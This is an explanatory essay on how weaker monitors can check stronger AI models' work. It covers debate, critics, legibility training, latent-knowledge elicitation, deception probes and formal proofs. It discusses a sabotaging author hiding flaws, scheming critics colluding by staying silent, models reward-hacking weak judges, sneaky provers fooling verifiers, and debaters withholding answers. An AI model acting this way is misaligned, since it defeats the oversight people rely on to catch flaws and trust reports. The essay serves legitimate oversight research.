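Cryptographers have faced this problem with two American standards that contained numbers nobody had explained in public. The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American communications and breaks foreign codes, had helped develop both standards.

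An IBM team developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES) around 1974, and it became a national standard in 1977. The method was public, including the eight tables, called S-boxes, that scramble the message. But IBM kept secret its reasons for choosing the numbers in those tables.

*Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security*, by Branstad, Gait and Katzke, reports that the National Bureau of Standards asked outside experts in September 1976 for their opinions of the mathematical properties of the proposed Data Encryption Standard (DES). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) dates what seems to be the same workshop to 1977. It reports that the participants considered DES sound but complained that they couldn't assess it fully without all the design criteria. IBM replied that the NSA had asked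 it not to discuss some of what the testing had revealed.

Critics suspected that the NSA had weakened DES to create a secret way in. The committee concluded that the NSA had not tampered with the design, although it had persuaded IBM that a shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes. The full study behind this conclusion was classified, so outsiders had to take it on trust.

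The S-boxes turned out to protect DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that outsiders didn't yet know. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then studies how the results differ. If the S-boxes turn one difference into another too predictably, the pattern reveals parts of the secret key.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally disclosed the criteria. For any difference between two inputs to an S-box, there are 32 possible pairs of inputs, and at most eight of them may produce the same difference between outputs. Each S-box that the difference passes through therefore cuts the chance of a predicted pattern to a quarter or less. The designers aimed for an average of at least 1.6 such S-boxes in each round of scrambling. Over 12 rounds that makes about 19, and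 if they act independently the chance of the whole pattern is at most

(1/4)¹⁹ ≈ 1 in 275 billion.

IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis since 1974. Coppersmith explains that IBM, after discussions with the NSA, withheld the design criteria for DES because they would have revealed the attack, which works against many other codes. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began studying the technique in 1988, and the first published description appeared in 1990. They write in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* that they learned of IBM's earlier knowledge only shortly before the book went to the publisher.

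Coppersmith helped design DES and acknowledges having strong opinions about it, but outsiders don't have to rely on his word for its strength. Biham and Shamir estimated that their attack would require about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the target's machine.

Outsiders could judge the short key much more easily, because that required no secret knowledge. At a workshop in August 1976, one scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every possible key within a day. Others disagreed about the cost and the time, but they could all follow the argument.

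The second standard, Dual_EC_DRBG, generates the random numbers from which computers make secret keys. The Bureau's successor, NIST, published it in 2006 with two constants and no explanation of where they came from. Whoever chose the constants could have known a secret number relating them, which nobody else could feasibly calculate. Anyone with that number and 32 bytes of the generator's output could predict everything it produced afterwards until it received a fresh random start. Outsiders could therefore show that a back door was possible, but not that anyone knew the number needed to use it.

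This time, some outsiders recognised the danger before the standard came out. Two members of a standards committee, both from the company Certicom, described such a back door and ways to prevent it in a January 2005 patent application. In August 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson publicly explained the problem and demonstrated it with their own constants. The security company RSA still kept the generator as the default in one of its products until 2013. That September, *The New York Times* reported that leaked NSA documents appeared to confirm a deliberate back door, and NIST withdrew the generator in 2014. The newspaper didn't publish those documents, so the evidence for a deliberate back door is strong but incomplete.

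The two standards had once looked alike to outsiders. Both contained unexplained numbers, and an agency with the skill and motive to plant a weakness had been involved in both. If designers are as likely to keep quiet about a strength as about a weakness, their silence shouldn't change how likely anyone thinks sabotage is.

Designers can spare outsiders this guesswork by explaining their constants. They can, for example, derive them from something they didn't choose, such as the first digits of pi. A reviewer who knows too little to judge the constants can still repeat the derivation. For Dual_EC_DRBG, choosing the two constants by a public random procedure would have addressed the suspicion of a back door, though not other criticisms of the generator. The standard let users choose their own constants, but only products that used the original ones could get an important government certification.

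Filling the DES S-boxes with arbitrary numbers, such as digits of pi, would probably have made them less resistant to the attack. IBM could instead have published its criteria, which would have let anyone count the pairs and confirm that the S-boxes met them, but this would have revealed the attack.

A derivation is convincing only if the designers had little freedom in choosing it. The first digits of pi are a fairly natural choice, but digits starting at the four-millionth place would need an explanation. Suppose one constant in a million has a hidden weakness. If a designer could plausibly defend 1,000 different derivations, the chance that at least one produces a weak constant is about 0.1%. With a million derivations, it is 63%. A standards committee can limit that freedom by agreeing on the derivation before anyone calculates the constants.

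## Giving the monitor the knowledge it lacks

Outsiders couldn't properly judge the DES tables because IBM withheld information they needed. A developer seldom has a reason to withhold information from its own monitor, and judges in the reference tests graded far better once they had a correct answer. But whoever runs such a test already knows which fact the judge is missing. In ordinary review nobody knows that, so the developer needs ways to supply knowledge before anyone has noticed it is missing.

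### Documents, searches and tools

The easiest way to give the monitor this knowledge is to let it look things up. Python's documentation explains how the rounding function treats halves, and a monitor that reads that entry and has the contract can see that the billing program breaks the contract. But a monitor that assumes halves always round up has no reason to read the entry. Letting the monitor run the code has the same limit, because the monitor would have to choose to test a half such as 2.5.

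For language rules, the developer can make lookups automatic instead of leaving them to the monitor. A conventional program can list every library function that the author's code calls and attach the documentation for each. Code of a few hundred lines might call 60 functions, so this adds little work, and the monitor sees the rounding rule even if it wouldn't have looked it up. Compulsory lookups also seemed to help with the astrophysics citations that Zubeldia and colleagues tested. The documentation has to match the version in use and come from somewhere the author can't edit. No such list exists for rare inputs or for what a specialist field considers normal.

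*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used models to judge whether solutions to hard science problems relied on the reasoning the problems were meant to test or reached the answer by a shortcut. The judges tended to miss shortcuts on problems beyond their own ability. According to the paper, closing this gap will probably require judges with tools and web access. But extra instructions can have side effects. GPT-5.2 flagged 46% of a set of 300 solutions because it treated rules meant to narrow the definition of a shortcut as permission to flag more, while Gemini and Claude each flagged about 26% of the same set.

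Searching can also make a reviewer more confident in wrong answers. In an experiment in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched online to check long answers written by GPT-4. They became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. So did a second group that also received GPT-4's advice on how to research its claims.

### Human specialists

A specialist can recognise a flaw without anyone first working out which fact the monitor lacks. The main drawback is the time this takes. At the pace of the clinicians in *FindTheFlaws*, reviewing 1,000 pieces of work would take nearly 500 hours, so the developer has to choose which work to send. It can't leave that choice to the monitor, which won't flag work for a flaw it doesn't detect. A fixed rule is safer, such as having a pharmacist read every program that calculates a dose.

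Researchers had hoped that people without special knowledge could do much of this work by questioning the model. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than the model alone or people without it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise trusted the model.

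That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't. Suppose a person knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they score

0.20 + 0.80 × 75% = 80%,

which is five points better than the model alone. If a newer model is right 95% of the time, they score 96%, and the person adds only one point.

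In their own experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants would know, on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban. The 192 participants were right 55% of the time at first and 71% after talking with a model, but the model's answers were right 75% of the time. Showing people the model's arguments for both possible answers did not make them more accurate overall, though it did when the model was wrong.

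These findings are less discouraging for sabotage than for honest mistakes. Correcting a model's honest mistake requires someone who knows something the model doesn't. A saboteur knows about its own flaw, so a specialist only needs to know as much about that point as the saboteur does. Specialists therefore remain useful even against a saboteur that knows everything they know, unless it can find a flaw that no available specialist would recognise.

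### How a debate works

A second strong model may have the knowledge that the monitor lacks, and it costs much less than a specialist. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed using one in 2018, in a method called debate:

1. Two equally capable models defend different answers to a question, such as whether a program bills customers correctly.
2. They argue for several rounds, and each can attack the other's claims.
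3. The dispute narrows to a claim that a weaker judge, either a person or a model, can check.
4. The judge picks a winner. If the developer is training the models, the winner gets the reward.

Suppose two models disagree about the total of a million invoices, far more than the judge can add up. Each model states a subtotal for each half of the invoices. Since their totals differ, they must disagree about at least one half, so they split that half in the same way. After at most 20 rounds, the honest model has narrowed the disagreement to a single invoice, which the judge can read without having to search for the error itself.

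*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how a debate could work in code review. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The code's author traces the steps and defends the result. The critic then disputes a step that calls a library function, and the author cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can check the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

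### What experiments with debate have found

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Debate did better on every kind of task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. Debate also did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but the results of that comparison were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and coding.

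Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. A strong model answered programming or logic problems and defended its answers. In the debates, the same model also played a critic that could agree or disagree. A weaker judge then decided whether each answer was correct. The researchers scored the judges with F1, which falls with both misses and false alarms, and averaged it over correct and incorrect answers. The last two columns show how often the judge had done its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

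| Author and critic | Judge | Gain from adding the critic | Own checking, no critic | Own checking, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

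In the first three pairings, the critic raised the judge's catch rate by 7 to 10 points and left false alarms about the same. In the last two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic's objection instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate these conditions from general ability. A simpler prompt also halved the first gain, to 7.3 points. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, so a developer may not need a full debate for everyday review.

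Debate has also helped people with little knowledge of the subject. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 participants on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and about half the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy brought no improvement. The score after debate was still only 7.6 percentage points above the 50% expected from guessing between the two answers.

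Results for AI judges varied. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges were similar, a minority that started out right gave up its answer more often than a minority that started out wrong, so discussion can remove the only correct objection on a panel.

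Judges may find concrete evidence easier to use. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) found, in a small sample, that human judges tended to be more accurate when they relied on physical or material evidence.

A critic can also make a judge harder to exploit during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a weaker judge accepted its answers. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

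But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers solved this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit can leave too little room to explain a subtle flaw.

### Arguments in which neither side can find the error

In the invoice example, the honest model can work out which half contains the error. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, found that an honest debater often can't do this in longer arguments. They had people debate physics questions, and a dishonest debater could often produce an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

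Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long. A computer can prove that the number has smaller factors without finding any. Suppose a dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but it may have to find a factor to say which one, and nobody can feasibly do that. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate, since a judge might learn to distrust arguments of this type. They found the physics arguments much harder to tell from honest ones.

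Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false. If neither debater knows which one, the honest debater can only say that each step has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A judge who checks one step at random will almost certainly find it correct, just as they would if the whole argument were sound. The judge would have to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the error, so debate would save hardly any work.

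The problem also affects honest experts, who may know something from long experience but be unable to prove it to a layperson step by step. A chemist may be right that a product needs another hour of drying but have no short argument for it. If the judge accepts only what the two sides can establish through argument, it will reject some of this knowledge.

Prover-estimator debate is a response to the problem. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, explain the steps:

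1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives the probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process with that claim until they reach one that the judge can check directly.

The judge also checks whether the estimator's probabilities in each round are consistent with its earlier ones. The prover gains if it correctly predicts the direction of an error and loses the same amount if it is wrong.

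The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose a programmer submits an enormous function that surely contains bugs, but the estimator can't say where. It can still give low probabilities to the claims that the function's parts work. If the prover doesn't know where the bugs are either, it can't tell which of these probabilities are wrong, so its predictions are no better than chance and it gains nothing on average by lying.

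The drawback is that the judge may reject sound work. If a true claim depends on 1,000 steps that all have to hold, an estimator that gives each one a 99.9% chance can put the whole claim at

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

It would be almost impossible for the prover to convince the judge that 99.9% is too low. An argument from independent evidence is less sensitive to errors in the estimated probabilities. Suppose a claim holds if at least three of five independent tests are right. If each test has a 90% chance of being right, the claim has a 99% chance of holding. If the estimator lowers each test to 85%, the claim still has a 97% chance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments stable. If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the result is a false alarm rather than a missed flaw.

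Brown-Cohen and Irving acknowledge that they don't know whether most questions have stable arguments. In the discussion below their post, Barnes praised the mathematics but said the method didn't solve the examples in her original account. A later version of the proof corrects an error in the first version's definition of stability.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report a failed attempt to train models this way. The models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the theory and the training method. But their starting model had only one billion parameters and sometimes failed to state a valid probability, so the result is weak evidence of what stronger models would do.

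### Whether the critic would speak up

One commenter asked Irving what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't, which is the usual situation in sabotage. Irving replied that the theory assumes both models have the same knowledge, and that a stronger prover could make arguments the estimator couldn't defend against. The estimator therefore has to know about as much as the prover, which usually makes it an untrusted model too.

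If both models are scheming, the critic may recognise the flaw and say nothing. Engels and colleagues point out that simple debate assumes the two sides really oppose each other. A monitor can use an objection from a critic it doesn't trust if it can check the objection itself, but it can't check why a critic stayed silent. An untrusted critic can therefore help the monitor catch more flaws, but the developer shouldn't accept work just because the critic raised no objection.

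Rewarding the critic whenever the author loses gives the critic a reason to point out problems. In the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, both roles used the same model, and training with these opposed rewards still improved its accuracy when the researchers had prompted it to misbehave. A scheming model may be harder to correct, since it could give up reward to protect its aims. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore calls for evidence that the model isn't giving up substantial reward. Debaters might also withhold their best answers so that training can't reinforce them, and AISI lists preventing this as an open problem.

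A critic from another company is less likely to share the author's aims. It may still share the author's mistakes, as the frontier judges tested by Hossain and colleagues did, but in sabotage the author knows the flaw is there.

### Teaching authors to write work that a weak checker can follow

A developer can also train the author model to write more clearly. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained models in three roles over repeated rounds (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, 2024). A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong solutions that fooled it.

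Ideally, training would produce a verifier with two properties:

- Completeness: it accepts every correct solution that the helpful prover writes.
- Soundness: it rejects every wrong solution, whoever writes it.

As training went on, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also checked the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although nobody had trained the model on their reactions. But they checked the sneaky prover's solutions less accurately, so solutions that fool a small verifier can also fool people.

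Training the model to write checkable solutions made it less accurate. It solved about 60% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, suggest dividing the work between two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

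In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was right 57.0% of the time, and the rewritten solutions were right 56.9% of the time. A single model they trained in the earlier way was right only 22.3% of the time, which they suggest may be partly because it had no chance to reason before writing its solution. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

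Clear writing helps most when the monitor has the necessary knowledge but loses track of a long or tangled argument. It helps less when the monitor lacks a fact. The rounding line in the billing program is already plain, and the monitor still accepts it. The author would have to explain that the function turns 2.5 into 2, which a saboteur has good reason to leave out. The verifier's training may be more useful here, because a monitor that practises on sneaky solutions with known answers can learn facts it lacked, though only about the kinds of flaw the sneaky prover produces.

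### Reading what the author knows

The most direct remedy would be to get the missing fact from the saboteur, since it knows what is wrong with its work. Barnes and Christiano describe the aim as getting models to honestly tell people everything they know. But when people can't check the truth, training tends to reward whatever answer sounds plausible to them.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, set out the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The owner watches through a camera, but a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system may know from its other information that the diamond is gone, while the owner sees nothing wrong. ARC asks how to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions about what the system knows.

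The obvious method is to reward the reporter for correctly answering many questions to which people know the answers. This would reward a reporter that truthfully translates the system's knowledge, but it would equally reward one that works out what a person looking at the camera would believe and says that. The two give the same answer whenever the person is right, so their answers to those questions don't show which one is truthful.

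Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse by rewarding a reporter that imitates the monitor over one that is truthful. Suppose a developer trains a reporter on 10,000 questions about programs and uses the monitor's verdicts as the correct answers. If the monitor is wrong on 100 of them because it doesn't know the rounding rule, the truthful reporter scores 99% and the imitator scores 100%. Even if the developer could remove those 100 questions, both would score 100%, so training still wouldn't favour the truthful reporter. ARC considered several ways to favour it and described how each might fail.

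Even a successful form of debate would not fully solve this problem. Barnes notes in her comments on prover-estimator debate that models may know things that can't be justified by any argument people could understand.

Probes read a model's internal activity directly, without asking it anything. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes to recognise deceptive answers from Llama 3.3 70B. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers in their tests. The researchers still considered this insufficient for a robust defence.

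A probe for deception could help a monitor that doesn't understand the flaw, because the probe looks for signs that the author is being dishonest. But researchers have to train it on deception they can recognise or have asked for, and the internal activity of a model that is really scheming may be different. The probe would also miss honest mistakes.

Developers can also probe the monitor itself, as Cichoń and Dmitruk did with their classifier for vulnerable functions. If a monitor holds knowledge that its verdicts don't use, reading that knowledge out would improve the catch rate without raising doubts about trust. Probing can't supply a fact the monitor never learned.

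The author's written reasoning can supply the missing fact as well as reveal an intention. If the billing program's author writes that Python will round 2.5 down although the contract requires 3, the monitor has the rounding rule when it needs it.

The author's written reasoning is becoming a less dependable source of this knowledge. In September 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The monitor is most likely to lose facts that the author finds too easy to mention. A strong programmer doesn't need to write out how Python rounds, so it may leave that rule out of its reasoning even if it isn't trying to hide anything.

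## Accepting only work that can be shown correct

Even if a developer never learns which facts a monitor lacks, they can change how it handles work it can't confirm. A monitor normally accepts work unless it detects a flaw. The developer can instead require it to accept work only if the author supplies evidence that the monitor can check. Anything it can't confirm goes back to the author or to a human specialist.

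In the earlier example of 1,000 sound pieces of work and 20 flawed ones, a monitor that lacks the one fact behind all 20 flaws accepts about 950 sound pieces and 19 flawed ones. Suppose the monitor instead requires evidence that work is correct, and the author can provide it for 400 of the sound pieces. If no flawed piece can pass the check, the monitor accepts only those 400. Rejecting the other 600 sound pieces is a large loss, but the developer knows about that loss, whereas it wouldn't know about 19 flaws in accepted work.

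### What Rice's theorem rules out

No automated checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program behaves well. The same is true of any other property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The mathematician Henry Rice published this general result in 1953.

Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any program will ever delete a customer's records. For any program X that can't touch the records itself, one could write a second program that runs X and then deletes the records. The second program deletes them only if X eventually finishes, so the checker could be used to find out whether X finishes. But no program can determine that for every X, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936, so a perfect checker can't exist.

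The theorem allows a checker that sometimes rejects harmless programs. For example, a checker could reject every program that contains a command that can delete records. It would wrongly reject the new program whenever X runs for ever, but it would never accept a program that deletes records. A checker that rejected everything would be equally safe, so a safe checker's value depends on how much useful work it accepts. An honest author can often rewrite a rejected program in a form that the checker can confirm.

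### Code that arrives with a proof

George Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applies this idea to programs from strangers. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is mechanical, so the method leaves the hard part to the author:

1. The recipient publishes a policy, such as that a program may read only the memory it has been given.
2. The author writes the program and a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
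3. The recipient's own software reads the program and works out exactly what has to be true for it to obey the policy.
4. A small checker confirms that every step of the proof is valid and that the proof establishes that statement.
5. If both hold, the recipient runs the program. Otherwise it rejects it.

The third step prevents an author from proving something about a harmless program and sending a different one. If somebody alters the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program still obeys the policy.

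The recipient has to trust the policy, the rules of logic, the software that works out the statement, the checker and the computer they run on, but not the author or the tool that found the proof. The trusted parts can be the same for every program, so specialists can examine them just once. In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2003), Appel and colleagues cut the trusted code to fewer than 2,700 lines.

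A monitor that can run such a checker doesn't need to understand the author's code. If the billing program's policy requires rounding halves up, no valid proof exists for a version that turns 2.5 into 2. The checker will reject that version even for a monitor without knowledge of how Python rounds. Someone has to describe Python's rounding function correctly in the checker's rules, but only once.

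### Restricted languages

Some programming languages provide part of this protection with much less work, because their rules are strict enough for the compiler to confirm certain properties without a separate proof. Rust's compiler, for example, checks which parts of a program may use each piece of memory and for how long. When it can't tell in advance whether a position lies within a list, it adds a check that stops the program if the position is outside the list. Ordinary Rust code therefore can't read beyond the end of a list, one of the operations that C leaves undefined. The compiler also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite.

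Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year involved unsafe use of memory. Google reported that such flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, as its programmers wrote more of their new code in memory-safe languages. In *Rust in Android* (2025), Google estimated that its Rust code had about 0.2 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust figure is based on a single near miss in about five million lines, and people have had less time to find flaws in newer code, but neither is likely to explain such a large difference.

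Most of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues described were of this kind, so a developer that insisted on Rust could use a monitor with far less knowledge of them. Rust lets programmers mark passages as "unsafe", which suspends some of the compiler's rules, but a simple search finds these passages and a specialist can review them. Rust doesn't help with flaws like the one in the invoice website, which don't break any rules about memory.

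### How well models write proofs

Stronger guarantees require the code's author to write proofs, which is still much harder for models than programming. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 1,006 contest problems in Rust. Each problem has a formal specification, a precise statement of which inputs are allowed and what the output must be. A tool called Verus checks proofs that a program meets its specification.

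The table gives first-attempt success rates. For the proof column, the models received a correct program and a correct specification. For the last column, they received only a description of the problem and had to produce everything else.

| Model | Program | Specification | Proof | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 57.2% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 27.2% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
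| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 22.6% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 12.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 0.2% |

A developer that accepted only proved programs, and allowed GPT-5.5 one attempt at each proof, would have rejected 86% of these correct programs. More attempts help, especially with feedback. On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 20.5% when given ten independent attempts at each and on 48.5% when given ten rounds of repair, in which it saw its failed proof and Verus's error messages.

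Letting an author resubmit rejected work is much safer with a proof checker than with an ordinary monitor. A monitor whose verdicts vary between readings may eventually accept a flawed program by chance, but a proof checker rejects an invalid proof every time unless the checker itself has a fault. The developer also has to forbid commands that declare a claim true without proving it, as Xie and colleagues did.

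Company software would probably be harder to verify than these problems. Xie and colleagues left out tasks that needed features Verus didn't support, such as floating-point arithmetic (the usual way computers handle decimals). They also discarded problems that their coding agent and then a human expert couldn't verify in a combined time of about 40 minutes. Even among the remaining problems, the median proof was 94 lines long, for a program of 33 lines. But the study dates from May 2026, and OpenAI's mathematical results that autumn suggest the strongest models are getting much better at writing proofs.

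### Mathematics that few people can referee

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, produced by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. Few people can referee work like this. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee couldn't understand the one on one of his favourite problems.

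Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in the manuscripts come with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. Anyone can run the check without knowing the subject. If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no extra assumptions, the statement written in Lean is almost certainly a theorem. But somebody still has to confirm that the statement means what mathematicians intended. The research organisation Epoch AI had AI translate 18 of the 68 problems in one of its collections into Lean, and warned that the translations might contain errors.

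For the other 58% or so of the main results, readers have to rely on human review. OpenAI acknowledged that some of them could contain errors, and on 7 October it withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more to correct proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

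The blogger thezvi notes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. This is only weak evidence that Lean kept errors out of the manuscripts that had Lean proofs, because a single error caused all three withdrawals and more than half of the main results had no Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious. Infobae reports that he is mainly worried about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked.

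### When the checked proof differs from the written one

Even if Lean accepts a theorem, the written argument for it may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a small example. The theorem is that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof wrongly claims that p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², which would make p(0) equal to −1 when it is really 1. They gave this proof to GPT-6 Astra and asked for a Lean version. The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but the written proof is still wrong.

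Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. To bound one function's derivatives (its rates of change), the written paper uses four additional derivatives of another function, but the Lean version needs five and so proves a weaker claim. Another bound differs in both what it states and how it is proved. The researchers make no claim about whether the written proof is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

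The mismatch matters to a mathematician who wants to use an intermediate result from the paper, but not to someone who needs only the final theorem. A similar mismatch in software could be more serious if an author proved something about a translated version of a program and the company ran the original. Proof-carrying code avoids this because the recipient's software derives the statement to be proved from the program it will run.

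Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, even harder than deciding whether programs finish. Like Rice's theorem, their claim is about methods that must work in every case. People can still confirm that a particular theorem has been translated correctly, and a developer can refuse to rely on any theorem whose translation they can't confirm.

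Some claims are published without evidence that outsiders can check. In late October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. A monitor that accepts only work that can be shown correct would have to treat that result as unproved, however likely it seemed.

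### When the specification leaves something out

A proof shows only that work meets its specification. If the people who wrote the specification lacked relevant knowledge, a flawed program can still have a valid proof.

For example, a routine might be meant to sort a list of invoices by amount, with a specification that requires each amount in the output to be at least as large as the one before. Given 40, 25 and 40, a correct routine returns 25, 40 and 40. But the specification would also permit 1, 2 and 3, or an empty list, because its writers forgot to require that the output contain the same invoices as the input.

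A hasty correction might require the same values to appear in both lists. The output 25 and 40 would then still pass, although one customer's invoice for 40 has disappeared. The specification needs two conditions:

- output[i] ≤ output[i + 1] for every position i that has another after it
- each value occurs exactly as often in the output as in the input.

Only 25, 40 and 40 now passes. The specification still doesn't limit how long the routine may take or forbid it from sending the list to somebody else.

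Experts make such omissions too. Xie and colleagues found 60 specifications in their collection that permitted wrong outputs. In one problem, a program has to give the first and last positions of a number in a list, or −1 for both if the number isn't there. The original specification also accepted −9 and −8.

The CompCert compiler shows how well proofs can work and where they can fail. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues spent about six years of computer time trying to make it translate programs wrongly. They found no such errors in the parts that had been proved correct, but found some in every other compiler they tested. However, CompCert had previously produced faulty code for one type of processor, because its formal description of that processor left out a limit on the size of a number. The proof relied on that description, so it could be valid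 even though the code was wrong.

One reply to this objection is that a specification describes what people want, so someone who knows the business can judge it without knowing the programming language. For example, the company's accountant can confirm that halves should round up. But a specification may not be quick to read. In VeriContest, the median specification was 26 lines long, almost as long as the program.

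A stronger reply is that specifications can be reused. One good specification of sorting works for every sorting routine, and Rust's memory rules apply to every ordinary Rust program. Correcting an omission once protects all later work, whereas a monitor reading code has to recognise the flaw again in each program. A saboteur can still look for omissions, so someone other than the code's author should write the specification.

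The developer can also test a specification by giving it wrong outputs to see whether it rejects them. Xie and colleagues found the 60 omissions this way, using a median of 2,610 wrong outputs per problem, many of them from deliberately altered programs. The method can miss an omission that none of the wrong outputs reveals. A rival model might find more omissions, as a critic does in debate, by producing a bad output that the specification permits. The monitor could then check that single example, although it might need a specialist to confirm that the output is bad.

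### Work that nobody can specify

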